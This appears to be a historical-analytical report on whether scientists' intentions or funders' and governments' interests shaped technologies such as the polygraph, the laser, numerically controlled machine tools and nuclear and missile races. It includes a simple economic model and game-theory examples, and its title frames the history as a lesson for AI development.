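# Scientists' intentions and the interests of funders and governments: which has shaped technologies, and what the record implies for AI

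## What is being compared, and how a case can be scored

Scientists and inventors usually have a purpose in mind for their work, and it often differs from that of the governments, companies and foundations that pay for it. Historians of technology have long argued over whose purpose shapes the result. The atomic bomb is the best-known case, but historians have had the same argument about machine tools and genetic engineering. The question now also matters in practice to people who work on artificial intelligence (AI) and hope their intentions will influence what it becomes.

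In this report, a *scientist* is anyone who does the technical work of discovery or design, including a self-taught inventor. A *patron* is whoever pays for or commands the work, whether a government, an armed service, a company, an investor or a foundation. One person can be both, such as a researcher who founds a company and finances its laboratory. A *stated aim* is what a scientist said the work was for, recorded before anyone knew the outcome. A *trajectory* is the course a technology takes: what people research, which design wins, how people use the technology and who controls it.

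### Four points of decision

Because a trajectory has several parts, "who decided?" rarely has a single answer. It helps to look separately at four points.

- **Choice of research.** Someone decides which problem gets money and people.
- **Choice of design.** Several versions might work, and one wins. An early lead can then bring *lock-in*, the state in which a design has become too costly to displace, even by a better one.
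- **Use.** Buyers and commanders put the finished thing to work, sometimes on tasks its makers never considered.
- **Later control.** Courts, legislatures or owners set rules for a technology that already exists.

A *control right* is the recognised power to decide what people work on or how they use a result. Different people may hold it at each point. For example, a physicist can freely choose a problem but have no say over the weapon that results.

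### How large-scale patronage arose

Governments paid for inventions long before they paid for research on a large scale. Nextgov's *Funding the future* recounts how the United States backed Eli Whitney's plan for muskets with interchangeable parts in the 1790s. Large-scale research funding came with the Second World War. According to Moreno's *The Rise and Unraveling of America's Science Pact*, many academic leaders at first hesitated to let government money shape their research, but the urgency of the war and the sums on offer overcame their reluctance. In 1943 the US Army took a risk on ENIAC, a room-sized electronic computer, because it needed artillery tables faster than people could calculate them.

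The arrangement continued in peacetime. Defence-related agencies were the principal patrons of American civilian science from 1945 to 1957, according to Kevles in *Cold war and hot physics*. But the National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation left the choice of research largely to scientists, by funding the projects that scientists themselves judged most promising.

US defence agencies funded the early experiments with neural networks in the late 1950s, but private companies now do the leading work in AI. The *frontier labs*, the companies that train the most capable models, answer mainly to investors and customers, who can include governments.

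### The scoring method

Scoring a case means recording four things at each decision point: the scientist's stated aim, the patron's aim, the outcome, and the *counterfactual*, which is what would have happened if one thing, such as the funder, had been different.

The first three entries can mostly be filled in from documents, but they may not show who shaped the outcome. If scientist and patron wanted the same thing and got it, we cannot tell from the outcome which of them mattered. If they disagreed and the patron's aim prevailed, the patron may have decided the matter, or a rival may have left the patron no choice either. If the scientist's aim prevailed, that is evidence of the scientist's influence only if the patron could not have hired someone more willing. Much therefore depends on *replaceability*, which is how quickly and cheaply a patron can get someone else to do work that a scientist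 has refused.

Counterfactuals are guesses, but some are better than others. Simultaneous invention is good evidence that a particular scientist was replaceable. Comparing countries that had the same science but different patrons gives some idea of what the patrons contributed.

### A worked case: the polygraph

The polygraph, or lie detector, records signs such as blood pressure, breathing and sweating while an examiner asks questions. The examiner infers from changes in these signs whether the subject is lying. The modern version began in the spring of 1921, when August Vollmer, the police chief of Berkeley, California, asked John Larson, one of his officers, who had a doctorate in physiology, to build a deception test.

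Vollmer's aim is fairly clear. American police at the time often extracted confessions by the "third degree", beating suspects or depriving them of food and sleep. According to the historian Ken Alder in *The Lie Detectors* (2009), Vollmer hoped to replace this with a humane technique and to make the police themselves obey the law. In an interview with the Chicago broadcaster WTTW (2023), Alder called the device "a way to constrain the police themselves".

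Larson stated his aim in a long article, *Present Police and Legal Methods* (1925). The article appeared four years after the first machine, so it is imperfect evidence of what he wanted in 1921, but it precedes nearly all of the polygraph's later use. Larson objected to the third degree on humanitarian grounds and because it produced false confessions. One of his examples is a fifteen-year-old boy whom two officers hit with a club and a hose until he confessed to fifty burglaries, of which he had committed five or six. Larson wanted examiners to test suspects before any interrogation began. He thought the records might be used in court once researchers had developed the necessary standards and data. He also held that no one should ever be hanged on the strength of such a test, though it might save an innocent man from the gallows.

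Scientist and patron, then, agreed on the choice of research but diverged from the design onwards. The best single account of how they diverged is PBS's documentary *The Lie Detector* (2023). Larson's machine was a delicate laboratory assembly. Leonarde Keeler, who had been Larson's assistant while still at high school, rebuilt it as a robust, portable box that an ordinary police officer could operate. He patented his version, and it won out over Larson's.

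Police departments showed little interest in the machine for about ten years. Then a federal report of 1931 exposed the extent of police brutality, the Supreme Court banned confessions obtained through violence, and departments needed another way to get them, which Keeler offered. He credited the machine's success largely to its "psychological effect" in bringing about confessions. He also found a second market, testing more than a thousand bank tellers and shop clerks in his first two years in Chicago. After the war the government had him test workers at its uranium plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where about five thousand people eventually took the test every six months. The State Department used the machine in a purge of gay employees in which a thousand people lost their jobs.

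*Scientific Validity of Polygraph Testing* (1983), an Office of Technology Assessment study for Congress, cites an estimate that by the early 1980s more than a million tests a year were given outside the federal government, 300,000 of them for employment. (The essay *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, in Issues in Science and Technology, attributes the whole million to hiring, which the study does not support.) Federal agencies other than the CIA reported only 22,597 tests in 1982. The study also found that research had not established the polygraph's validity for screening personnel, so employers had adopted it without the evidence that Larson had wanted courts to wait for.

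Courts did wait for scientific acceptance. In 1922 a trial judge in Washington, D.C., refused to hear testimony from William Marston, a lawyer and psychologist who had tested a murder defendant, James Frye, and believed his denial. The appeals court agreed the next year, ruling that a scientific technique must have won general acceptance in its field. The judges excluded Marston's own blood-pressure test, not Larson's machine, although Smithsonian magazine's *Why the Creator of One of the First 'Lie Detectors'* and other popular accounts treat the decision as a ruling on the polygraph. Most courts later excluded polygraph results too, though the Office of Technology Assessment lists exceptions, including New Mexico and Massachusetts.

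Legislatures restrained employers' use of polygraph tests. The Office of Technology Assessment found that by 1983 some eighteen or nineteen states and the District of Columbia had laws against making employees take the test, though employers reportedly had ways around them. Testing remained legal in the other states. In 1988 Congress passed a law that generally prevents employers from using lie detectors on applicants and staff, according to the Department of Labor's *Fact Sheet #36* (2008). Use fell by ninety per cent, according to PBS. The law did not apply to government agencies. *Pentagon Puts Roughly 50 Joint Staff Members Through Polygraph Tests* (Loving, 2026) reports that investigators looking for the source of Pentagon leaks in 2026 tested roughly fifty members of the Joint Staff. Some of the country's highest-ranking officers took the test in the same inquiry, according to CBS News'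 *Top military officials faced polygraphs over leaks of sensitive information*.

The scores come out as follows.

| Point of decision | Whose aim the outcome matched | Likely course without Larson |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of research | Larson's and Vollmer's alike | Someone else builds a deception test |
| Choice of design | Keeler's, and that of his police customers | Unclear, since Keeler learned the technique from Larson |
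| Use | That of police, employers and security agencies | Much the same |
| Later control | Larson's in court; in the workplace, that of employers' critics, first in some states and from 1988 in Congress | The same |

The evidence for the right-hand column is good in the first and last rows. Jill Lepore's *On Evidence* shows that Marston was testing blood pressure as a sign of deception before he finished his undergraduate degree at Harvard in 1915, and Larson called his own first paper on the subject *Modification of the Marston Deception Test* (1922). The National Academies' *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) reports that the scientific literature variously credits the modern instrument to Benussi in 1914, Larson in 1921 and Keeler in 1933. An outcome can match a scientist's stated aim without that scientist having caused it. Larson's caution played no part in the exclusion from court,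 because the case that set the rule concerned Marston's test.

Comparing different patrons instead of different scientists leads to a different conclusion. Europeans had studied the same bodily signs, but PBS reports that countries outside the United States largely ignored the lie detector. That suggests American police forces, employers and security agencies were responsible for its spread in the United States. The comparison is rough because countries differ in much besides their patrons. There must also have been some interest abroad, since the Office of Technology Assessment thanked specialists at police institutes in Canada and Japan for their help.

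### Three sources of error

A stated aim has to come from before the outcome, because regrets voiced afterwards are among the least reliable evidence. Late in life Larson described the polygraph as "a Frankenstein's monster, which I have spent over forty years in combatting". He died in 1965, so by his account he was already fighting it by 1925. Yet in an article that year he called deception tests an "indispensable part of all investigations", suggested testing every criminal suspect, and explained how to let a suspect's worry about the result lead to a confession. Larson did have early doubts. In his first big case, a series of thefts at a Berkeley women's residence in 1921, a student confessed and left town, and the thefts resumed. But his late remark leaves out his early enthusiasm, so anyone who scored the case from it would record a wider gap between inventor and police than the documents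 of the 1920s support.

A second error is to list cases from memory, which will exaggerate how often scientists lose, because inventions that escaped their inventors' control are better known than those that did roughly what their makers hoped. Larson was writing a book on fingerprinting when he took up the lie detector, and Vollmer promoted both techniques. Fingerprint analysis has since had decades of standards and oversight, as Issues in Science and Technology points out, and when examiners made conspicuous mistakes, expert panels revised the methods. It is a fair example of scientific policing going more or less as the reformers intended, but far fewer people tell its story than the lie detector's. The remedy is to choose the class of cases first, such as every forensic technique that police took up between the wars, and then score all of them.

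The third error is to assume that scientists all want the same thing. In the case of the polygraph, Larson hoped to study criminals and perhaps to cure deceit. Keeler, according to Alder, gave police and prosecutors the confessions they had always wanted. Marston wanted to bring his test into court and made sweeping claims for its accuracy. He later offered Larson $30,000 to endorse his lie-detector tests of razor blades for an advertising campaign, according to a writer whom PBS interviewed; Larson refused and reported him to the FBI. The claim that the scientists lost control of the polygraph is therefore true of Larson but not of Keeler, who prospered.

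When scientists disagree in this way, patrons can also choose among them. Police departments did not have to overrule or persuade Larson, because they could buy from Keeler. The scientists who end up in charge will therefore tend to share the patrons' aims, and the agreement will look spontaneous. It would also be a mistake to assume that patrons agree with one another. Vollmer wanted to restrain the police, while Jimmy Walker, the mayor of New York, thought the nightstick more effective than any scientific idea.

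### Four views of who decides

One view is that whoever pays decides, and scientists' intentions matter only when they suit a patron. A second is that competition between states or firms decides for everyone, because a patron or scientist who holds back falls behind a rival. A third, more hopeful view is that scientists can steer a technology when they have *leverage*, meaning they can grant or withhold something a patron needs and cannot soon get elsewhere. The fourth is that most scientists wanted what their patrons wanted, so the two seldom conflicted.

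## The view that whoever pays decides

Patrons can decide the course of a technology without dictating experiments, because they determine which fields grow, how many people train in them and which of the resulting designs sell. A scientist may choose every problem freely within those limits and still help to produce what the patron needs. If this view is right, scientists keep that freedom only while a patron finds it useful.

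### American physics after 1945

The best-known argument of this kind is Paul Forman's *Behind quantum electronics* (1987), a history of American physics from 1940 to 1960. Forman quantified what he could, above all funding, and the historian David Kaiser (2020) presented the results in a lecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Spending on basic research in physics, meaning open-ended work not tied to a particular device, grew 25-fold in about fifteen years from the eve of the Second World War. Defence-related agencies supplied 96 per cent of the money for academic research of this kind in 1949 and 98 per cent in 1954, although the National Science Foundation, a civilian body, had existed since 1950.

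The percentages count funding from both the Department of Defense and the Atomic Energy Commission as defence money. The Commission was nominally civilian but ran the nuclear weapons complex, and it paid for most of the large particle accelerators. Kaiser's slides, *Cold War Classroom* (2020), label the whole sum "from military", which is easy to misread. The figures show who paid for academic physics, but not that 98 per cent of it had a military purpose.

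Forman went further and argued that physicists had only "the illusion of autonomy", because the military was using them when they thought they were using its money for their own ends.

Stuart Leslie made a similar case about MIT and Stanford in *The Cold War and American Science* (1993). The essay *Science policy and the Cold War* quotes him at length. MIT ran the Lincoln Laboratory, which worked on air defence, and Stanford had a laboratory for electronic communications and countermeasures. Leslie argued that military technologies defined what a generation of scientists and engineers studied, what they built and where they went to work. By his account, MIT's engineering programmes prospered financially and intellectually, but some of those who had gained most came to feel that the needs of the national security state had shaped how engineers were taught.

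The best support for Forman may be that the Atomic Energy Commission built accelerators, which had little bearing on weapons. According to Kaiser, the Commission's scientific advisers said in 1948 that one large new machine was enough, but the Commission built two to protect physicists' "morale". In an internal memo of 1951, it calculated how many accelerators to build by allowing one for every five physicists who wanted to use them. In 1953 three-quarters of the physicists who had completed doctorates with the Commission's support went to work for it. This suggests that a patron could get the trained people it needed from research whose results it had no use for.

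### The maser and the laser

Quantum electronics, the field in Forman's title, began with the maser, which amplifies microwaves by stimulating excited molecules to give up their energy in step. The laser does the same with light. Charles Townes and his colleagues at Columbia University ran the first maser oscillator in 1954, and the armed services funded the laboratory where Townes worked.

Bromberg's *The Birth of the Laser* (1988) covers the next six years in enough detail to compare what each party wanted. Early in 1957 a staff member of the Air Force's research office suggested to Townes and other Columbia physicists that they extend the maser to shorter wavelengths. In September Townes wrote down his first ideas for a maser that would work with light. In July 1958 he asked the same office for money to build one, and it soon agreed. He said he wanted it for high-resolution spectroscopy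 (the study of matter through the light it absorbs and emits) and for measuring length precisely.

Gordon Gould, a graduate student at Columbia, had similar ideas and had a notebook describing them notarised in November 1957. He listed uses including spectrometry, radar and communications, and thought a focused beam might heat matter to the temperatures of nuclear fusion. He then joined TRG, a small company that got most of its income from military contracts. TRG asked for $300,000 from the Advanced Research Projects Agency, which the Pentagon had set up after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. The agency was interested in beam weapons, among other things, and had more money than it could easily spend. It gave TRG $999,000 and made the programme secret.

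Theodore Maiman built the first laser in 1960 at the Hughes Research Laboratories, with company money rather than funds from either contract. He used a ruby crystal that his supervisor thought unpromising. By the end of the year there were five kinds of laser, all from industrial laboratories, while the Columbia group was still struggling with potassium vapour that attacked the seals of its apparatus. Military funders had therefore encouraged the research but had not chosen the design that worked first.

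Military funders still had considerable influence. Maiman had just designed a ruby maser for the Army's Signal Corps, and he learned of his rivals' difficulties at a conference that Townes had organised at the request of the Office of Naval Research. *Cold War science* (Physics Today, 2016) reports that the Department of Defense paid for a third of all research and development in American industry in the 1950s. It also reports the historian Benjamin Wilson's argument that hopes of shooting down missiles with lasers gave rise in the early 1960s to nonlinear optics, the study of how very intense light behaves in materials. If Wilson is right, a military aim opened up a branch of physics, even though much of the work in it was open university research.

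It is harder to say what would have happened without the Air Force. Five kinds of laser appeared within months of one another, but this is weak evidence that any one scientist or patron was dispensable, because the groups were not independent. Several had started from a paper that Townes and Arthur Schawlow of Bell Telephone Laboratories published in December 1958, and Gould had talked to Townes about lamps before he notarised his notebook. The Air Force's absence seems more likely to have delayed lasers than to have prevented them.

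Bromberg also gives a reason to doubt that physicists and the military were separate groups, one of which could use the other. Academic physicists sat on defence committees, and officials in the military research agencies were often strongly loyal to their scientific disciplines. Companies let physicists follow their own interests because physicists were scarce.

### Kevles's reply

Kevles did not dispute that defence agencies had paid for most of the work, but he disagreed with Forman about the effect. He argued in 1990 that physics flourished under this patronage, in high-energy particle physics as well as in the branches of electronics with direct military uses, and he called the result "a diversification of physics". According to Wang's *The politics of big science in the Cold War* (1995), Kevles also held that most physicists welcomed the arrangement and were not unhappy about contributing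 to national security.

Physicists could have been content with their work even if their funders directed it, so their contentment does not settle who was in charge. The useful question in this dispute is what the same physicists would have studied if someone else had paid. One way to approach it is to look at cases where physicists asked defence agencies for something with no military use.

Wang examines such a case. In April 1957 physicists at Stanford asked the Atomic Energy Commission, the Department of Defense and the National Science Foundation for $78 million to build an electron accelerator two miles long, and for $14 million a year to run it. Their proposal justified the expense almost entirely by the machine's value to high-energy physics. The agencies argued for more than a year over who should pay and on what terms, and the Commission insisted on tight control of costs, but in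 Wang's account none of them tried to change the machine's purpose. The White House formed its view by relying on a scientist, James Fisk of Bell Laboratories, who preferred the Stanford design to a more speculative one from a group of Midwestern universities. In May 1959 President Eisenhower announced that he would ask Congress for about $100 million.

The physicists therefore got the research and the design they wanted, which favours Kevles. But their patrons had their own reason for agreeing. Fisk had recommended the accelerator for national prestige as well as scientific merit, and after Sputnik Eisenhower presented it as proof of American determination to excel in science. The Cold War largely explains why the accelerator got so much money.

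Kaiser tests Forman's argument differently, by looking at what physicists taught. In the 1930s American courses on quantum mechanics dealt with philosophical puzzles, such as what an observer does to the thing observed. In the 1950s most of them dropped the puzzles and drilled students in calculation. Kaiser found no correlation between the style of a department's course and the jobs its students took, as might be expected if military patrons or industrial employers had wanted students trained to calculate. Class size did matter. Lecturers gave 13 per cent of their material to questions of interpretation in courses averaging about 13 students, but less than 3 per cent in courses averaging about 39. In Western Europe, where enrolments put little pressure on teachers, textbooks kept their long philosophical sections. Essay questions returned to American textbooks after enrolments collapsed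 around 1970.

Government money had helped to fill the classrooms, so patronage did change how physicists thought about their subject, but it did so through overcrowding. No patron seems to have been trying to rid physics of philosophy. Kaiser accuses Forman of "dollar determinism" for passing over such intermediate steps. The example also shows the difference between two claims that Forman tends to combine: that money shapes science, and that it does so as the patron intends.

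None of this directly settles what would have happened to research without military money. The best evidence would compare what physicists planned before they received that money with what they did afterwards, and make the same comparison for countries whose armed forces paid for little physics. Forman would be right if only the Americans had moved towards problems useful for weapons and dropped others, and Kevles would be right if they had kept their old problems and added new ones. The accelerator and the laser fit Kevles's account of physicists' choices somewhat better, while the growth of nonlinear optics fits Forman's.

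### Record-playback against numerical control

Machine tools are a better test, because two designs existed at the same time and the funder backed one of them. Machine tools, such as lathes and milling machines, cut metal to shape. Machinists used to guide them by hand with cranks and levers. By the end of the Second World War, engineers could drive them from a tape but still had to work out how to get the instructions onto the tape.

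*Social choice in machine design* (Noble, 1979) describes two solutions. One was record-playback, which General Electric, the toolmaker Gisholt and a few smaller firms developed in 1946 and 1947. It still relied on the machinist's skill, because a machinist made the first part by hand while a magnetic tape recorded the machine's movements. The machine then repeated those movements from the tape.

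Numerical control replaced the machinist's demonstration with coded instructions. A programmer converted the drawing of a part into a mathematical description, worked out the cutting tool's path along as many as five axes, and broke the path into hundreds or thousands of these instructions. The idea came from John Parsons, a Michigan subcontractor who made helicopter rotor blades for companies supplying the Air Force. In 1949 he persuaded the Air Force to pay for its development. He passed most of the research to MIT, which demonstrated a working milling machine in 1952.

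Until 1953 the Air Force and MIT campaigned to interest machine-tool builders and aircraft companies in numerical control, but only one firm, Giddings and Lewis, put in its own money. In 1955 the technology's promoters persuaded the Air Force to change its order for a stockpile of machine tools from machines that traced a template to numerically controlled ones, although the only complete example was in the MIT laboratory. The Air Force paid to buy, install and maintain more than a hundred of the new machines in its contractors' factories, and paid the contractors to learn to use them. Noble estimates that the military spent at least $62 million on developing and spreading the technology between 1949 and 1959. The machine-tool industry's research spending rose eightfold between 1951 and 1957.

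The Air Force also wanted a programming language that could handle five axes and let work move quickly between plants in case of mobilisation or enemy attack. The resulting system, MIT's APT, was powerful but cumbersome, and it needed large computers and mathematically trained programmers. Many aircraft plants preferred their own simpler languages, but their senior managers imposed APT because they wanted Air Force contracts. In Noble's view, this held back simpler languages for a decade and shut out small firms that could not afford the system.

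Record-playback, meanwhile, all but disappeared. Giddings and Lewis bought Gisholt and shelved its version. General Electric demonstrated its own to aircraft and machine-tool companies and met with little enthusiasm. One visitor asked for "something that will do what we say, not what we do". Noble gives several reasons for the failure:

- Neither record-playback nor hand control could make the complex parts that the Air Force wanted, which needed cutting along four or five axes.
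- Numerical control promised larger savings on templates, on the fixtures that hold a part in place, and on skilled labour.
- The Air Force subsidised only numerical control.
- Engineers thought record-playback old-fashioned, because it relied on human skill.
- Managers wanted to take control of the work away from machinists.

Noble stresses the managers' motive, which he thought other accounts left out. General Electric began its automation project soon after the largest strike in its history, led by machinists, and kept the project secret. Parsons did not tell the union in his own plant what he was doing. A senior engineer at General Electric told Noble that record-playback left control with the machinist, while numerical control put it firmly in management's hands, and "why shouldn't we have it?" These are recollections from many years later, but a 1968 British study supports the point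 about control. Machinists in the study kept their pay and their control of the whole process only where the machines used record-playback or a similar system that they programmed themselves.

There is good evidence that managers wanted control, but weaker evidence that this wish decided the matter, since almost no company was willing to pay for numerical control before the Air Force created a market. Specialmatic, another method that machinists could program themselves, using keys and dials, also failed. *The politics of programming*, an excerpt from Nicholas Carr's book *The Glass Cage*, describes the praise it received from the trade press. But Specialmatic had no Air Force subsidy either, so we cannot tell from its failure whether managers' preferences or public money mattered more. Noble's sources are also incomplete. In *Forces of Production* (1984, reprinted 2011), the book that followed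 his essay, he writes that vital Air Force records no longer existed when he began.

Historians were divided about the book. *David F. Noble* (2011), a memorial article in *Technology and Culture*, records that Carroll Pursell expected it to become a classic, while the labour historian David Brody called its approach dogmatic and said the military and industry wanted different things. Merritt Roe Smith admired the research but thought Noble had neglected economic explanations. Smith's objection has some merit. By Noble's own account, record-playback could not do the Air Force's hardest jobs, although the publisher's description of *Forces of Production* calls the rejected methods "equally promising". It was a serious alternative for simpler parts, and Noble complains that the small workshops that made them never had the chance to try it.

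B. Kuttner, who ran a tool-and-die company in Michigan, objected in a 1984 letter to The New York Review of Books that small workshops had taken up numerical control. He cited a trade association's estimate that about 90 per cent of the machines in use were in "job shops", which make parts to order in small batches. Most firms in his trade had fewer than ten employees. He had never seen the new technology succeed without an experienced machinist in charge, and he thought it made the machinist's work more intellectual.

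James Fallows, who had reviewed Noble's book for the magazine, replied with a 1983 survey. Plants with more than a hundred workers owned 60 per cent of numerically controlled equipment, and a job shop could be a department inside a large factory, so Kuttner was wrong to picture the typical user as a family firm. But those plants also owned 60 per cent of all machine tools, so numerically controlled equipment was no more concentrated in large plants than machine tools in general. The smallest establishments were also increasing their share as prices fell.

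What small workshops did in the 1980s does not explain why numerical control won in the 1950s. By the 1980s the industry may have been locked in to the method the Air Force had paid for, with suppliers and training built around it. Kuttner's letter is better evidence about how the machines were used, and on this Noble partly agreed with him. Noble argued that the outcome on the shop floor depended on the relative strength of managers and workers, and often disappointed the people who had chosen the machines. The Air Force's money determined which design won, but not who would control the machines in every workshop. The Air Force also did not come up with numerical control. Parsons sold it the idea, and he and the engineers at MIT gained a great deal from the sale.

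### Why a patron pays for control

Many patrons leave scientists alone, which may seem odd if patrons can direct them. *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation* (Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein, 2008) offers an economic explanation. In its model, universities commit to leaving scientists free, while companies keep the right to direct them and use it.

Suppose one scientist is working on the last stage of a project, and the product is worth V if the work succeeds. The scientist can follow a practical line of research, which succeeds with probability p, or another line, which may be more interesting but cannot yield the product. A scientist who is free to choose accepts an ordinary wage, R, and will prefer the practical line with probability a. A scientist who has to follow the less attractive line bears a burden equivalent to losing z in wages. Nobody knows beforehand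 which line the scientist will prefer, so a scientist who gives up the choice asks for R plus the expected cost of doing so, (1 − a)z.

The patron's expected return is therefore:

- with a free scientist, apV − R;
- with a directed scientist, pV − R − (1 − a)z.

Subtracting the first from the second gives the gain from control, (1 − a)(pV − z). The gain is positive when pV, the expected value of the practical work, exceeds z, the burden of being made to do it.

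If a and p are both 0.5, V is 100 and z is 20, directing the scientist at the last stage raises the expected value of the work from 25 to 50 and adds 10 to the wage, so the patron gains 15. Success at the stage before that brings only the right to attempt the last stage, which is worth 35 to the patron if the ordinary wage is 5. By the same formula, directing the earlier stage yields 0.5 × (17.5 − 20), a loss of 1.25, so the patron does better to leave the scientist free. Aghion and colleagues prove that, in general, if control is worth having at one stage, it is worth having at every later stage.

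A patron who cares only about the final product will leave scientists alone in the early stages, because their freedom does little harm to the patron's aims while the product is far away. The freedom physicists had in the 1950s is therefore compatible with both Forman's view and Kevles's. A case counts against the view that patrons decide only if scientists get their way late in a project, when the patron wants something else and could hire other people.

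Aghion and colleagues cite a study by Scott Stern that gives some evidence for the extra wage. Among new biology PhDs who had several job offers, jobs that gave them some freedom to pursue or publish their own research paid roughly 20 to 30 per cent less. The true pay gap may be larger, because people who would never work under direction do not collect offers from companies and so do not appear in the data.

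Patrons can also take control too early. In one example in the paper, a product needs eight successful stages. The chance of final success is 7.8 per cent if universities keep the first three stages, but 4.4 per cent if a company buys the idea after the first, because the company pays researchers more and so hires fewer. The example exaggerates the difference by assuming that academic researchers cost nothing. A scientist who strays from the practical line may also start an entirely new line of research, but a company paying the higher wage will not find it worth pursuing if it is many stages from a product.

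Many companies do allow some freedom, and Aghion and colleagues mention that 3M and Google let certain employees spend a day a week on their own research. They explain this by the effort that supervision takes, since a manager has to understand the work before directing it. That effort is worth more as the work gets closer to a product, so the same company interferes more in the later stages. Managers also interfere less when the work is hard to understand, which gives scientists some say that their contracts don't grant them.

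Two of the model's assumptions favour patrons. The first is that the supply of scientists is unlimited, so a patron can always replace anyone who refuses. The second is that scientists care about how they spend their days, not about what the product is for. In the model, a physicist who objected to a weapon would just have a very high z, and the patron would hire someone else.

This view also treats the value of the product as fixed, when it may depend on who finishes first. Maiman's managers at Hughes pressed him to publish in 1960 because they feared Columbia would be first.

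## The view that competition decides for everyone

The managers at Hughes could tell Maiman what to work on, but they could not make Columbia wait. Even a patron with full control over its own scientists may have little choice about what to ask of them if a rival will do the same work and gain from it. On this view, it hardly matters whether the scientist or the patron decides, because both face the same pressure. States that decline a useful weapon lose to states that build it, and firms that decline a cheaper process lose their customers, so eventually every remaining competitor uses the technology.

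### Dafoe's selection mechanism

The idea is a form of *technological determinism*, a term that scholars mostly use to dismiss other people's claims. The political scientist Allan Dafoe has defended a version of it, partly by separating claims that are often made together. One is that technologies develop along a path that people, even powerful people, do little to choose. Another is that technologies change how people work, fight and govern. A person can accept either claim without the other. Numerical control, for example, changed factory work a great deal, but the Air Force chose to back it. Milder determinists hold only that a large technical system is hard to redirect once people have built factories and careers around it, which is close to lock-in, or that machines have social effects nobody planned.

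The milder versions don't explain why nobody stops a technology that most people would rather do without. Dafoe attributes this to selection among competing groups. Historians of technology have a saying that a new technology merely opens a door, to which Dafoe replied in a 2025 interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours that "it's military economic competition that forces us through". When a technology first appears, most groups can ignore it or use it as they please. Then one group uses it in a way that brings a military or economic advantage. This puts pressure on the others, which either copy that group or lose resources to it, and nobody has to intend the result.

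Western powers threatened both China and Japan in the nineteenth century. Japan's new rulers began to rebuild the state and economy on Western lines after the Meiji Restoration of 1868, while China began comparable changes about three decades later, after losing a war to Japan. But thirty years is most of a working life, and Chinese officials had real decisions to make in that time. Dafoe allows for this by arguing that whether determinism is true depends mainly on the scale one looks at. A historian who follows one workshop for ten years may be right to see people making choices, and another who compares states over two centuries may be right to see that those which industrialised prevailed.

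The mechanism also requires that the technology give a real advantage, that others be able to copy it, and that those who decline it suffer for it before circumstances change. Most countries ignored the polygraph without any obvious penalty. Market competition did not select numerical control before the Air Force paid for it. Aircraft plants then adopted the APT programming language to compete for Air Force contracts. The Air Force got its way through rivalry between firms, so the case supports the view that patrons decide at least as strongly as it supports Dafoe's view.

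### When a rival leaves no choice

Suppose two states are each deciding whether to build a dangerous weapon. The table gives the value of each outcome to one of them, and the other's position is the same.

| | Rival holds back | Rival proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 3 | 0 |
| State proceeds | 4 or 2 | 1 |

The outcome depends almost entirely on the value of proceeding alone. If it is 4, a state gains 1 by proceeding whatever its rival does, since it gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back and 1 instead of 0 if the rival proceeds. Both states therefore proceed and get 1 each, though both would have preferred 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Better intelligence about the rival would not help, because a state would proceed even if it knew its rival would hold back.

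Now suppose that proceeding alone is worth only 2, perhaps because the weapon is expensive and frightens the neighbours. The state then wants the weapon only if its rival is getting one. If *q* is the probability that the rival proceeds, the expected values are:

- for holding back, 3(1 − *q*);
- for proceeding, 2(1 − *q*) + *q*, which is 2 − *q*.

Holding back is better whenever *q* is below one half, so the state's decision depends on what it believes about its rival. If each state fears that the other will probably proceed, both do, and each takes the other's programme as proof that it was right.

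The threshold of one half depends on the numbers chosen. If the rival is so dangerous that the state values the rival alone having the weapon at −8 instead of 0, the threshold falls to one in ten. Knowing the rival's decision in advance then becomes very valuable. At the threshold, the state can expect 1.9 whichever choice it makes. If it knew the rival's decision first, it would hold back nine times in ten and get 3, and proceed the other time and get 1, for an average of 2.8.

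Restraint is possible even in a prisoner's dilemma if the two states face the same choice repeatedly and each can see what the other did. Suppose each state holds back until the other proceeds, and then proceeds in every later round, and that each values every round at a fraction *d* of the one before. Continued restraint is worth 3/(1 − *d*) and breaking it is worth 4 + *d*/(1 − *d*), so restraint is at least as good when *d* is one third or more. But the threat of retaliation does not deter a state if an early lead is permanent, and people feared that kind of lead with the atomic bomb.

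### Two races against rivals who were not racing

If beliefs drive races, it matters whether they are true. In *Are you really in a race?*, Belfield (2022) argues that they were false in two famous cases.

The first began with the physicist Leo Szilard, who had thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept it secret because of its military uses. In 1939 he and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about a possible atomic bomb because they feared that Hitler would get one. Germany had a uranium project, but in June 1942 it decided against a full bomb programme, partly because its physicists expected the work to take three or four years. Nearly all the American effort came afterwards. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) reports that the United States spent about $15 million in the three years before September 1942 and more than a hundred times as much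 in the next three. The American project's leaders still feared a German bomb because Werner Heisenberg, a Nobel laureate, was working for Germany, as *The Race for the Bomb* (Nuclear Museum) notes. *When bad history meets bad journalism* (Wellerstein, 2015) recounts that Alsos, an American intelligence mission, reported only in late 1944 that the Germans had never got very far.

The other race concerned intercontinental missiles. The Soviet Union tested one in August 1957 and launched Sputnik in October. In November the Gaither Report, written for President Eisenhower, warned that the United States was falling behind. The Air Force and the CIA expected several hundred Soviet missiles by 1961 at the latest, and perhaps by 1959. Daniel Ellsberg, a young analyst at the RAND Corporation, which advised the Air Force, worked seventy-hour weeks on how to deter a surprise attack. By his account,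 he learned in 1961 of a new intelligence estimate that the Soviet Union had four missiles, while the United States had about forty. Nikita Khrushchev, who had boasted of turning missiles out like sausages, had decided in 1958 against a large build-up.

Belfield suggests that the first mistake brought nuclear weapons forward by perhaps a decade and the second brought the missile build-up forward by about five years. A decade seems too long, because Britain had started work on a bomb in 1940 and would presumably have continued. Five years is more plausible, since the Soviet Union began to build up its own missile force roughly that much later. Belfield's objection therefore seems limited, because the American error changed the date of the build-up, but the Soviet Union still built the missiles in the end, as Dafoe would expect. A few years can matter, though. Belfield wonders whether states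 might have agreed to control nuclear weapons if the first had appeared after Stalin's death in 1953.

The missile gap also raises the possibility that a patron can create the appearance of a race. The American Army and Navy doubted the gap, but officials gave their dissent little weight. The Air Force, which would operate most of the new missiles, agreed with the alarming estimates. Belfield suggests that armed services and their suppliers have an incentive to exaggerate threats, because threats bring in money. The United States did not slow its missile programme when the gap turned out not to exist, which is hard to explain if fear of being overtaken was the only motive.

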